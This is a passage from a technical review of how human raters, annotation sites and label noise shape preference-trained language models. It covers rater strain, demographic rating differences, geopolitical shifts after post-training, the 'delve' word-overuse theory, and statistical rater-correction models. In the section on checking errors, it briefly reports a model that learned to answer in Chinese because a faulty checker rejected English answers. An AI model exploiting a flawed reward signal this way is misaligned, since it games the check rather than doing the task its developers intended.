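Strain could reach preference labels in two ways. A rater may spend the morning labeling violent material for a safety project and the afternoon comparing chatbot answers, or the comparisons themselves may involve abuse or suicide. If a fraction $f$ of labels comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the validating response by $\delta$, the pooled probability is

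$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

where $p_0$ is the probability without strain. With $f = 0.20$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even split becomes 53 to 47. More labels collected under the same conditions leave the 3-point shift in place, even if the raters are otherwise independent. The fitted reward gap is about 0.12, and under the idealized training formula with a penalty of 0.1, it multiplies the odds of the validating response by about 3.3. All these inputs are illustrative.

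The proposal also implies that labels can differ between sites even if the raters have the same values. If raters under strain produce 40% of the labels at one site and none at another, the two sites will differ by 6 points on such pairs.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions, most of which other causes could also produce:

| Prediction | Another possible cause |
|---|---|
| Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with their cumulative exposure to distressing content | The mix of tasks changes, or different people stay in the job |
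| Models show the style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on factual ones | The developer asked for warmth in those conversations |
| Models trained with different raters under different conditions diverge most on emotional prompts | Company policies also differ most on those prompts |
| Affected models answer distress with much more validation than redirection toward advice or help | Instructions told raters to reward empathy |
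| On borderline safety prompts, such as suicidal thoughts, affected models offer support more often than a standard refusal | The developer changed its refusal policy |

Checking the first prediction would test the proposed cause most directly, but it requires companies' records of what each rater saw and chose. The other predictions are about the trained models, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that deliberate design could produce similar patterns.

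Most of the evidence for strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, with little from preference ranking. The direction of the shift is also uncertain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk infer it from psychological research on how distressed people seek comfort, but an exhausted rater might instead prefer the shorter response.

The paper is a proposal and an audit plan and reports no results. Its planned pilot would collect five answers to each of 200 prompts from three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model. The pilot would test whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable, not whether strain causes the style. GPT-4o, rather than human raters, judged the new comparisons used to train Tulu, so any emotional style Tulu picked up from those comparisons would have come directly from another model. A causal test would compare raters' choices under neutral and stressful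 conditions, and it would need ethical review because it could harm the raters.

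## What changes in the trained model when the raters change

A difference between raters affects users only if it changes the trained model. The direct test is to train copies of one model on labels from different groups of raters, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. The experiments that come closest divide raters by demographic group or by country. None of them compares two annotation companies, so they are evidence about the effects of institutions only by analogy.

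### One model for each group of raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 raters through Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each rater judged five responses to prompts about gender. An "uncensored" chatbot wrote the responses, sometimes after being told, for example, to answer like someone who believes in patriarchy. German raters read machine translations that a native speaker had checked. Raters scored each response on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings of 1,761 items.

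Some groups rated differently even after the team allowed for other characteristics:

| Groups compared | Rating | Odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | 0.82 times |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 times |
| Black and White raters | Emotional awareness | 1.44 times |
| Germany and the United States | Toxicity | 0.93 times (not significant) |
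| Germany and the United States | Emotional awareness | 1.08 times (not significant) |

According to the paper, the first row shows that men found the responses 18% less toxic, but the figure is an odds ratio. If half of the women would rate a response above a given point on the scale, about 45% of the men would.

The raters' country made no significant difference to any of the five ratings. That is weak evidence against region effects in general, because both groups were Prolific users in rich Western countries. The team did not train separate models for the two countries, so the training results cover only gender, politics and ethnicity.

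Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each on women's ratings and another on men's, with equal numbers of ratings, and did the same for liberals and conservatives and for White and Black raters. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), pairing higher-rated responses with lower-rated ones. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 for toxicity and as either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness.

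Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters'. In both emotional awareness comparisons, GPT-4o-mini judged about five more answers in every hundred from the higher-scoring models to be emotionally aware. All three differences were statistically significant (p = 0.002, 0.010 and 0.001, respectively).

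These p-values pool seven models that all learned from the same ratings, so they are good evidence that the result does not depend on the model, but not that new raters from the same groups would reproduce it. The study had only 138 Black raters, who gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Since raters received their five items at random, only about a third of the items in that set would also appear in an equally large set from White raters, so part of the difference between the two models could come from the items rather than the raters. Training two models on two random groups of White raters would show how large a difference chance produces, but the study reports no such comparison.

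The results may also depend on the choice of scorer. Conservative and Black raters gave the original responses higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Raters who find most responses emotionally aware may give the model less to learn from. Or GPT-4o-mini may rate emotional awareness more as White liberals do, in which case the other models could still serve their own raters well. The team checked the scorer against two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement, but that check doesn't show whose standard the scorer and the experts share. Asking each group to rate all the trained models would help show which groups share that standard.

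### Who rated, compared with how the developer used the ratings

Ali and colleagues also varied the technical choices while keeping the raters the same. They merged the five-point ratings into coarser scales, combined disagreeing ratings in different ways, and replaced DPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model generates several answers and learns from how their rewards compare.

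| What changed | Difference in toxicity | Difference in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | 0.035 | Not significant |
| Liberals' or conservatives' ratings | Not significant | 0.049 |
| White or Black raters' ratings | Not significant | 0.046 |
| Five-point or two-point scale | 0.044 | Not tested |
| All ratings or majority vote | 0.084 | Not tested |
| All ratings or only unanimous items | 0.203 | Not tested |
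| DPO or GRPO, trained on both qualities | 0.139 | 0.055 |

Replacing all the male raters with women had less effect on toxicity than any of the technical changes in the table. For emotional awareness, the choice of raters mattered almost as much as the training method. DPO on all raters' emotional awareness ratings raised that score by 0.083, and the gap between the models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings was more than half that size.

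Changing annotation sites would rarely change the mix of raters so much. If the effect is proportional to each group's share of the labels, raising women's share from 40% to 60% would lower toxicity by about 0.007. But two sites can differ in more than one characteristic, and the effects could add up.

Majority voting may waste information about how strongly people felt. The paper goes further than its disagreement results support when it concludes that conflicting ratings carry a safety signal that majority voting discards. Using all ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 and majority voting by 0.158, but using all ratings provided 5,475 labels, while majority voting provided only one for each of the 1,761 items. Averaging each item's ratings also leaves one label per item and erases the record of who disagreed, yet it lowered toxicity by 0.229, nearly as much as using all ratings. The poor result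 for unanimous items (0.039) has an even simpler explanation, since raters disagreed on about 85% of items and the filter left little to train on.

The two-point scale had a similar disadvantage. The team dropped neutral ratings to create it, and a coarser scale also leaves fewer pairs in which one response is rated higher than the other.

### Neutral conversations from four countries

Raters could also influence a model on subjects they never discussed. A small student project tested this with conversations from PRISM, the nested dataset in which people scored replies to their own questions. The students left out conversations about values or controversial topics and took roughly 600 pairs of replies per country from raters in the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico. They used DPO to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on each country's pairs, then gave each copy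 questions from international opinion surveys.

If the training had passed raters' opinions on to the models, each model should have matched opinion in its raters' country best. The American and British models matched their raters' countries slightly better than the others, by 0.022 and 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Chilean and Mexican models matched theirs slightly worse, by 0.033 and 0.016. None of these differences was distinguishable from zero. All four models matched American and British opinion better than Chilean or Mexican opinion, probably because of Qwen's training before the experiment.

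The students also compared the writing style of the American and British models on 30 neutral prompts. Three of 22 features differed reliably. The American model's responses had more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British model's had more questions. One such difference would be expected by chance. A statistical classifier for telling the two models' texts apart was right 52.7% of the time, give or take 9.6 points, which is no better than guessing.

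This is a weak test, so its null result does not rule out transfer. Commercial developers train far larger models on far more than 600 comparisons. The students trained only one model per country, so random variation between training runs could hide a small effect or look like one. Because PRISM is nested, even a clear difference between the models might have come from the topics people chose.

### Random errors and consistent ones

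Random clicks only weaken a majority preference, while labels that all lean one way can reverse it. But some consistent differences do little harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences, such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", and added errors to the labels. The reward model scored 0.843 without added errors. Random errors reduced the score to 0.804 at a rate of 25%, 0.757 at 50% and 0.532 at 100%. With a systematic shift in the labels, the score stayed between 0.808 and 0.846.

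Their training method suggests why a shift could be harmless. It learns a score for each response and, separately, a set of thresholds that turn the gap between two scores into a grade. In simplified form, the probability that a rater's preference for A reaches grade $k$ is

$$P(\text{grade} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B-\zeta_k)}}$$

where $\zeta_k$ is the threshold for that grade. Take a gap of 1 and a threshold of 2 for "significantly better". About 27% of raters will then choose that grade or a higher one. If the whole workforce becomes readier to use strong words, the figure might rise to 50%. The model can fit this by lowering the threshold to 1 and leaving the scores of the responses alone.

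The thresholds can adjust for a change in how strongly raters express their preferences, but not for a change in which responses they prefer. A site that favors refusals, for example, changes the gap. The method also learns one set of thresholds for the whole dataset, so if two vendors' raters use "significantly better" differently, as the raters for HelpSteer3 may have done, the thresholds will be a compromise between them.

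Measuring error in real preference data is harder than adding it, because nobody knows the right answers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 125,334 of the 321,600 labels in Anthropic's public data as noisy, or 39%. That share is high, given that choosing at random would be wrong half the time. It is also close to the 37% of comparisons on which Anthropic's researchers disagreed with their raters, so many of the flagged labels may be ordinary disagreements. The paper finds most noise in complex or ambiguous prompts, where people with different values would also be likely to disagree. It warns that reinforcement learning amplifies errors in the reward model, because training pushes the language model toward whatever the reward model wrongly scores highly.

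How an error affects the trained language model depends on whether the model can exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments on mathematics and programming, where a program checks each answer and no human preferences are involved. Errors that the model could not exploit behaved much like noise, even when systematic. In one experiment, wrong reference answers lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points when they made up 10% of the data and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it. But when a checker wrongly rejected answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

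By analogy, the site differences that deserve the most attention are those tied to something a model can easily produce. If hurried raters at one contractor consistently prefer long answers with headings, a model can learn to write every answer that way. It can't learn a similar habit from raters who misread tax law questions in no particular pattern.

### Geopolitical bias before and after post-training

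Audits work backwards from released models. Developers often publish both a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a chat model, which has also been through post-training, meaning all the later stages of training. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared the base and chat models from seven laboratories: Meta, Google, Mistral in France, and Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI in China.

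The researchers wrote short accounts of conflicts between two countries, such as one in which a military aircraft strays across a border and the other side shoots it down. They then asked each model which country had acted more justifiably. To separate a preference for a country from a preference for a position, they swapped the order of the countries and the roles of aggressor and defender. They also asked which country had acted less justifiably, and kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which this usually reversed the answer, as it should.

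The result is a score for each model's tendency to side with China, in log-odds. Zero is neutral. These are the scores of the Chinese models when prompted in English:

| Laboratory | Model | Base | Chat | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| Zhipu | GLM 4 9B | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan | Baichuan 2 7B | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| 01.AI | Yi 1.5 9B | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

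A score of −0.15 means the model chooses China about 46% of the time, and +2.91 means it chooses China about 95% of the time. The three Western models moved away from China by 0.72 to 2.04. The models from six of the seven laboratories, all except Yi, therefore shifted in the direction that Bladon and Bent associate with the developer's region.

Qwen's shift is much too large to be due to chance, and it persisted in several checks. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to be as neutral as possible, its score on one form of the question fell from +3.09 to +1.37 but stayed well above zero. Qwen also favored an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, over one called Bretherland. The preference was weaker when Qwen could explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before answering. Its score when it answered was then +0.84, or a probability of about 70% for China.

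The general pattern across laboratories is less certain. If each laboratory were equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur 12.5% of the time (p = 0.125). A test that also uses the size of each shift gives p = 0.032. But GLM's base model behaves differently from the other six, and Bladon and Bent suspect that it had already received some post-training. Without GLM, the p-values rise to about 0.22 and 0.07.

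For Western laboratories, "toward the developer's region" means only "away from China". Mistral's chat model also disfavored France when prompted in English (−1.46) and favored it only when prompted in French (+0.45). Its English scores are doubtful because it put just 9% of its probability on the two permitted answers. The Western models sided against China least when the other country was the United States, which a simple preference for the American side would not produce.

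### Why the audit does not identify the raters

The comparison does not isolate the effect of human raters, despite the paper's title. Besides preference labels, post-training includes demonstrations, safety training and sometimes model-generated data. Bladon and Bent say they cannot tell which part caused the shifts, because the laboratories disclose too little.

Several explanations would fit Qwen's result equally well. Chinese raters may have preferred answers that took China's side. Alibaba may have instructed raters to follow a policy on political questions, in which case raters in any country would have produced similar labels. Demonstrations may have followed the tone of Chinese official sources. Training for some unrelated goal, such as a more decisive style, may have changed the model's answers about countries as a side effect. The base model may already have had the preference without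 showing it on multiple-choice questions.

A developer's nationality is also a poor guide to its raters' nationalities, as OpenAI's survey of InstructGPT raters showed. If an American company's model moves toward American views, the company's instructions are at least as plausible an explanation as the influence of raters in Manila.

Developers can help narrow down the causes of a model's behavior by publishing a copy of it after each training stage. *The One-Word Census* (2026) used such copies to find when models start giving the same one-word answers as each other. OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, gave the most common answer among 105 other models 23% of the time as a base model and 54% after fine-tuning on demonstrations. Its measured distance from the other models fell from 5.88 to 2.44 bits at that stage, then only to 2.18 after preference training and 2.15 after reinforcement learning.

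In that model, the demonstrations mattered most for this habit. The result leaves open how much human preference labels matter, because open developers often take their labels from models, as the developers of Tülu 3, another model tested, did. The same method could be applied to Bladon and Bent's questions, but to connect a shift with the raters, the developer would also have to repeat the stage where the shift appeared with different raters.

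### The word "delve"

The best-known claim that raters influenced released models concerns the word "delve", which ChatGPT used so often that readers began to treat it as a sign of machine writing. Willison (2024) summarizes a theory that the journalist Alex Hern published in The Guardian in April 2024. OpenAI and similar companies outsource annotation to countries such as Nigeria, where "delve" is an ordinary word in formal English, and the raters may have taught the model to use it.

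*Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025) quotes a version of the story in which "delve" comes from Nigerian text on the web, which doesn't require raters to have played any part. For Hern's version to be right, "delve" must be more common in the raters' English than elsewhere, raters must tend to choose responses that contain such words, and their choices must have caused the model to use them.

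Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched the International Corpus of English, which collects texts from many countries, for "delve" and 20 other words that ChatGPT overuses. They did not find these words especially common in any variety of English. But most of the national collections contain only about a million words. "Delve" appears roughly once per million words on Wikipedia, so at that rate a collection would contain it about once. If Nigerians used it three times as often, the Nigerian collection would have about three examples, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

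The size of the overuse is a bigger problem for the theory. In scientific abstracts that GPT-3.5 wrote, "delves" appeared 183 times per million words, compared with 0.3 in the medical database PubMed. Even a tenfold difference between dialects would explain little of this unless training magnified it enormously. The overused words also changed from one model to the next. In abstracts by the later GPT-4o-mini, "delves" fell to 23 per million, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. A stable regional dialect would not explain this change, although a new group of raters or a deliberate correction by OpenAI might.

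Juzek and Ward also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, about 58% preferred the version without it. Raters showed no clear preference between the other pairs. This doesn't refute the theory, since the raters were not Nigerian and some may already have learned to associate "delve" with chatbots. ChatGPT had also been prompted to include particular words in the abstracts, which probably made some of them worse.

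For their second experiment in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared how the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B continued scientific abstracts. The chat version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version. They then generated many abstracts from the same notes, without requiring any particular words, and paired those that had many of the words the chat version overused with those that had few. They recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa, from countries where English is widely used.

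These raters chose the abstract with more of the favored words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, but their test treats all 4,039 judgments as independent, although they concern only 30 pairs and each rater judged up to 20 of them. A second analysis allows for differences between pairs and raters, and gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The paper tests that estimate against zero, but the relevant comparison is an even split, and 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above 50% (p of about 0.13).

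A preference that small could still matter after training. It corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.10. In the idealized formula for reinforcement learning, a penalty of 0.1 would multiply the odds of producing the abstract with more favored words by 2.6. Matching the roughly 80-fold rise in "nuanced" would take a penalty near 0.02. But "nuanced" fits the theory poorly, because in pairs where the abstract with more favored words contained it, only 46.6% of raters chose that abstract.

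Neither experiment had a comparison group in Britain or the United States, so neither can show that African or Indian raters like these words more than other people do. The second experiment also excluded every abstract that contained "delve". Juzek and Ward suggest two other reasons raters might favor such words. One is that raters tend to be young, and most of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. The other is that raters in a hurry may take impressive vocabulary as a sign of quality, which would be an institution effect caused by working conditions. Their experiment was poorly suited to detecting this effect, because they removed 187 of the 400 participants, mostly for failing attention checks or answering too fast.

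The comparison of Llama's two versions has the same weakness as the geopolitical audit, since the chat version also went through instruction tuning and safety training. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause and say that instruction tuning is not known to produce overused words. *The One-Word Census* gives some reason to doubt this. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never answered "serendipity" when asked to pick a word. That answer appeared after fine-tuning on demonstrations, even though the word is rare in the post-training data, and preference training then made the answer less common.

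## Rater-effect models and how well they correct labels

If differences between raters can change a trained model, a developer may want to estimate the unwanted differences and remove them from the labels before training. ComBat does something similar for brain scans, but it adjusts continuous measurements. Researchers in educational testing have models for rating-scale scores that account for how strictly each examiner marks. Other statistical models estimate how often each rater answers a yes-or-no question incorrectly. All of these models produce corrected labels, but few studies have checked them against anything except more ratings.

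### The many-facet Rasch model

Suppose raters score responses from 1 to 5 on several questions, such as how accurate and how clear they are. For each step up the scale, say from 3 to 4, the many-facet Rasch model gives the log-odds that a rater chooses the higher score over the lower one:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta_i - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_k$$

- $\theta_i$ is the quality of response $i$.
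- $\delta_d$ is the difficulty of question $d$. If few responses earn high marks for accuracy, accuracy has a high $\delta$.
- $\rho_r$ is the severity of rater $r$.
- $\tau_k$ is the threshold for the step from $k-1$ to $k$.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the model to ratings of summaries and uses the same thresholds for all raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, give each rater her own thresholds. Their version can also detect centrality, because a rater who avoids both ends of the scale has widely spaced thresholds.

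Here is an invented example with one question ($\delta = 0$) and thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Response A has a quality of 1 and response B a quality of 0. A harsh rater has a severity of 1 and a lenient rater a severity of −1. The log-odds that the harsh rater gives A a 4 rather than a 3 are 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, so a 3 is more likely. For the lenient rater they are 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so a 4 is more likely. All four steps together give these expected scores:

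| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh rater | 3.00 | 2.13 |
| Lenient rater | 4.48 | 3.87 |

Both raters score A higher. But if the harsh rater sees only A and the lenient rater sees only B, B appears better by 0.87 points.

To correct this, the developer needs other responses that both raters have scored, from which the model can estimate their severities. An expected score of 3.00 means that quality minus severity is 0, so A's quality is 0 + 1 = 1. An expected score of 3.87 means that quality minus severity is 1, so B's quality is 1 − 1 = 0. The correction puts A ahead again. (A single real score would give only a rough estimate.)

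The two raters differ by 1.74 points on B but by only 1.48 on A, because the lenient rater's score for A is close to the top of the scale. The log-odds account for this, whereas subtracting a fixed number of points would not.

### Adding a site term

To include sites, an analyst can split each rater's severity into a part that everyone at the site shares and a personal part:

$$\rho_r = s_{g(r)} + u_r$$

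Here $g(r)$ is the rater's site, and the personal parts $u_r$ average zero within each site. Without that condition, the analyst could shift any amount between a site's part and its raters' personal parts without changing the predictions. For example, the harsh rater's severity of 1 might be 0.8 from her site and 0.2 of her own.

A single severity correction per site may not be enough. In Zhang and Esposito's study of the AI job interviewer, the stricter reviewer scored 1.40 standard deviations lower than his colleague on delays in the conversation, but only 0.13 lower on its structure. He also flagged critical failures less often, in 2.0% of recordings versus her 5.0%. Adjusting every score by his average severity would overcorrect some questions and undercorrect others. An analyst can instead add a term for each combination of site and question, or of site and topic, if the sites rated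 enough of the same items to estimate these terms.

If a rater is equally severe on every response, that severity cancels when they compare two responses, so the basic model is mainly useful for ratings of single responses, such as safety labels.

### Estimating error rates without known answers

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a model for categorical labels in 1979. In its yes-or-no form, it gives each rater two accuracy rates. Sensitivity is the probability that she calls a truly unsafe response unsafe, and specificity is the probability that she calls a truly safe one safe. If nobody knows which responses are truly unsafe, the calculation alternates between guessing the answers and grading the raters:

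1. Take the majority label as a first guess for each response.
2. Estimate each rater's sensitivity and specificity from those guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability that each response is unsafe, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle.

Suppose 30% of responses are unsafe. Two raters with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 70% call a response safe, while a third, with 95% for both, calls it unsafe. The two possibilities have these weights:

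$$\text{unsafe: } 0.30 \times 0.40 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 = 0.046 \qquad \text{safe: } 0.70 \times 0.70 \times 0.70 \times 0.05 = 0.017$$

The probability that the response is unsafe is 0.046/(0.046 + 0.017), or about 73%, so one accurate rater outvotes two mediocre ones.

The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently, but raters at the same site may not. If three of five raters have a team lead who calls every mention of a drug dose unsafe, those three will agree about doses. The model treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it will estimate that the other two often miss unsafe responses.

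The basic model also assumes that all unsafe responses are equally easy to recognize. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, tested this assumption on about 4,000 dental X-rays that the same five dentists had checked for early decay. They fitted 18 models, used each to simulate new ratings, and compared the simulations with the real ones. The Dawid–Skene model reproduced how often each dentist reported decay, but not how the five votes were distributed across X-rays (p < 0.001). The only models that passed both checks allowed some X-rays to be harder than others and gave each dentist separate rates for missing decay and for reporting decay that wasn't there. The test shows which models describe the dentists' ratings well, but not whether the inferred diagnoses were correct, because the team did not compare them with an independent diagnosis.

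### GroupAnno and shared bias

Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, added group effects to this approach and called the result GroupAnno. A rater's expected sensitivity is

$$\mu_r = u + \pi_{\text{group}} + \pi_r$$

where $u$ is the average across all raters, $\pi_{\text{group}}$ is the effect of the rater's group, and $\pi_r$ is her personal deviation. Specificity has the same form. The full model adds a separate effect for each of several characteristics, such as age and native language, and a developer could include site as another. Group effects help most with new raters. If a rater has labeled only ten responses, her group's average is a better guide to her error rates than those ten labels alone.

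Liu and colleagues first looked for group differences in labels of Wikipedia comments. Among comments that both groups rated, native English speakers labeled 16.9% toxic and non-native speakers 11.8%. The team had no true labels, so they measured each rater's bias by comparing the rater's labels with the majority's. Native speakers may have recognized insults that others missed, or non-native speakers may have been more tolerant, and this comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

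Two other tests did use known answers. One had simulated raters. In the other, five people had marked whether passages from meeting transcripts gave or asked for information, and 20% of the training data had labels that the team treated as true. The table gives the share of labels that each method recovered correctly:

| Data | Majority vote | Model of individual bias | GroupAnno |
|---|---|---|---|
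| Simulation 1 | 71.6% | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Simulation 2 | 75.1% | 91.6% | 92.6% |
| Meeting transcripts | 78.6% | 81.4% | 82.5% |

Most of the improvement over majority voting came from modeling individual raters, and the group terms added 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points. On the transcripts, another existing method reached 82.3%, almost the same as GroupAnno. The transcripts had only five raters, so a group may have been one or two people, and the test can hardly distinguish a group's bias from a person's. The transcripts are still an independent check, but on a task that has right answers more often than judgments of harm do.

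### A reanalysis of OpenAI's summary ratings

In the most relevant test on ratings of AI output, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used 6,312 ratings from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The ratings came from 15 trained raters, who scored summaries of 639 news articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and a rule that copies the first three sentences of an article. Raters scored each summary from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality.

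Agreement between raters was modest. On the 371 summaries that at least two people had rated, weighted kappa was 0.50 for accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence. These values are low partly because raters gave a 7 so often, which left little variation in the scores. On accuracy, for example, two raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time.

T5, whose training data included news summaries written by people, had the highest average score of the language models. Another model trained on such summaries came second, and a model trained with human feedback came third. After Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish adjusted for raters' severity and centrality, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries.

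They conclude that the raw scores misrepresent how good the models are. The data give several reasons for doubt:

- **One unusual rater.** Rater 10 was both harsh and reluctant to use the ends of the scale, and had scored summaries by the larger of the two winning models. That model's rise therefore depends on how well the analysis estimated one person's habits. The paper does not report the ranking without Rater 10.
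- **Thin overlap.** If nearly all of the 371 summaries had exactly two raters, they make up only about 6% of the total. Raters also scored different summaries of the same article, but this reveals their relative severity only if the analyst already knows how the summaries differ in quality.
- **Separate scales.** A joint model of all 19 sources could not be estimated, so the researchers fitted a separate one for each. Every fit has its own zero point, and the paper describes no step that links them. If one source happened to get harsher raters, its fit could treat their harshness as normal and leave the quality estimates too low.
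- **Changes without a rater correction.** A related model with no rater terms had already moved the larger human-feedback model from third place to second. Part of the change in ranking therefore came from replacing average scores with a statistical scale.

No evidence outside these ratings confirms the new order. A new panel in which every rater scored summaries from all 19 sources could test it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept rather than a definitive analysis, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

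### Hate-speech ratings by language models

*Rating the raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), which shares its title with the study of recorded depression interviews, used a larger dataset of 50,070 social media comments. A total of 11,143 people had answered ten questions about the comments, on subjects ranging from disrespect to calls for genocide. A Rasch model of their answers gave each comment a hatefulness score. The researchers held those scores fixed and estimated how readily nine language models flagged the same content.

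All nine language models flagged comments more readily than the median human rater. Sachdeva and Boudol then added a term for each combination of language model and targeted group. Of these 126 terms, 82 differed significantly from zero. For example, all nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity predicted. The same kind of term could show that one annotation site is unusually strict about religion and another about drugs, but this is only an analogy for human raters, since the raters in this part of the study were language models.

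As a partial check, the researchers built a hatefulness scale from the language models' answers alone. It ranked the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a correlation of 0.92, so the order is unlikely to depend on a few careless raters. But language models learn from human writing and may share human raters' mistakes, and the researchers didn't compare either scale with an outside measure of harm.

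### Raters whose standards change

The basic Rasch model gives each rater one severity for the whole project. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, let it change from one item to the next. In their model, a rater's severity toward the current item has an expected shift of

$$\text{shift} = a_r \times \theta_{\text{previous}}$$

where $\theta_{\text{previous}}$ is the quality of the item she rated just before and $a_r$ is how strongly it influences her. If $a_r$ is 0.2 and the previous response had a quality of 2, she will be harsher on the next one by 0.4 on average. The model also lets raters become better or worse at telling good items from bad ones as they work, for example through practice or fatigue. It differs from earlier models in which a rater's severity drifts gradually over time.

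To use the model, a developer must record the order in which each rater saw the items. Mignemi and colleagues tested the model in a simulation and applied it to ratings of smells and of clinical performance. The simulation can show whether the model recovers effects the researchers put in, but not how common those effects are among raters of AI responses.

Zhang and Esposito tested for gradual change in severity more simply, by comparing their two main reviewers separately in each of nine batches. The gap between them ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, with no clear trend. It varied more than expected by chance (p = 0.015), so constant severity was only an approximation. The AI interviewer's improvement also appeared when they used only the scores of the reviewer who had worked throughout. Neither check can detect a change that both reviewers share. If both become more lenient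 by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same and the interviewer appears to improve.

For that reason, Zhang and Esposito also checked a measure that did not come from reviewers. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% per month relative to tickets about technical problems, which agrees with the adjusted scores rather than the flat raw ones. This is the best outside check in any of these studies, but it supports only the direction of the change. Applicants also began arriving through different channels during the summer, and the new applicants may have been less inclined to complain.

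### The assumption of one true value

The main objection to these methods is that they assume each item has one true quality or category. Under that assumption, raters can differ only because some are harsher, more biased or less accurate than others. If a minority of raters has different values, the model treats their judgments as errors.

The Dawid–Skene calculation can turn a real division of opinion into near certainty. Suppose five raters each have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and half of all responses are unsafe. Four raters from one site call a response safe, and one from another site calls it unsafe. The calculation gives odds of $9^4/9 = 729$ to 1 that the response is safe, or a probability of 99.9%. That confidence is reasonable if the fifth rater made a mistake, but not if a fifth of the public shares her judgment.

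*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) measured this loss in a simulation with 150 raters, about a fifth of them in a minority group. As the two groups disagreed on more items, the Dawid–Skene model and four other standard methods still recovered the majority's labels but recovered fewer of the minority's. The paper's model, also called NUTMEG, estimates a separate true label for each group and how often each rater answers carelessly. It recovered most of the labels for both groups. Its estimates of how careful each rater was correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar model that assumes a single true label for each item.

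NUTMEG had an advantage because the simulated groups matched its assumptions. It also needs enough raters from each group. Five labels per item were enough to recover 92% of the minority's opinions when the minority made up 30% of raters, but even 15 were too few when it made up 10%.

On real data, Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on the corrected labels and compared their predictions with labels from a separate set of raters. Group labels improved the predictions for politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. This comparison is a suitable test of whether a method captures what each group thinks, but it cannot show whether a group is mistaken. If everyone at a site follows a badly written instruction, NUTMEG will treat the resulting labels as that site's true opinion.

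Models of pairwise choices can treat a minority even more harshly. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) notes that ranking methods typically assume equally reliable raters. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes versions of the Bradley–Terry model that relax this assumption. In one of them, rater $k$ reports the choice that the shared scores imply with probability $q_k$ and otherwise reports the opposite:

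$$P_k(A \succ B) = q_k\,\sigma(r_A-r_B) + (1-q_k)\,\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

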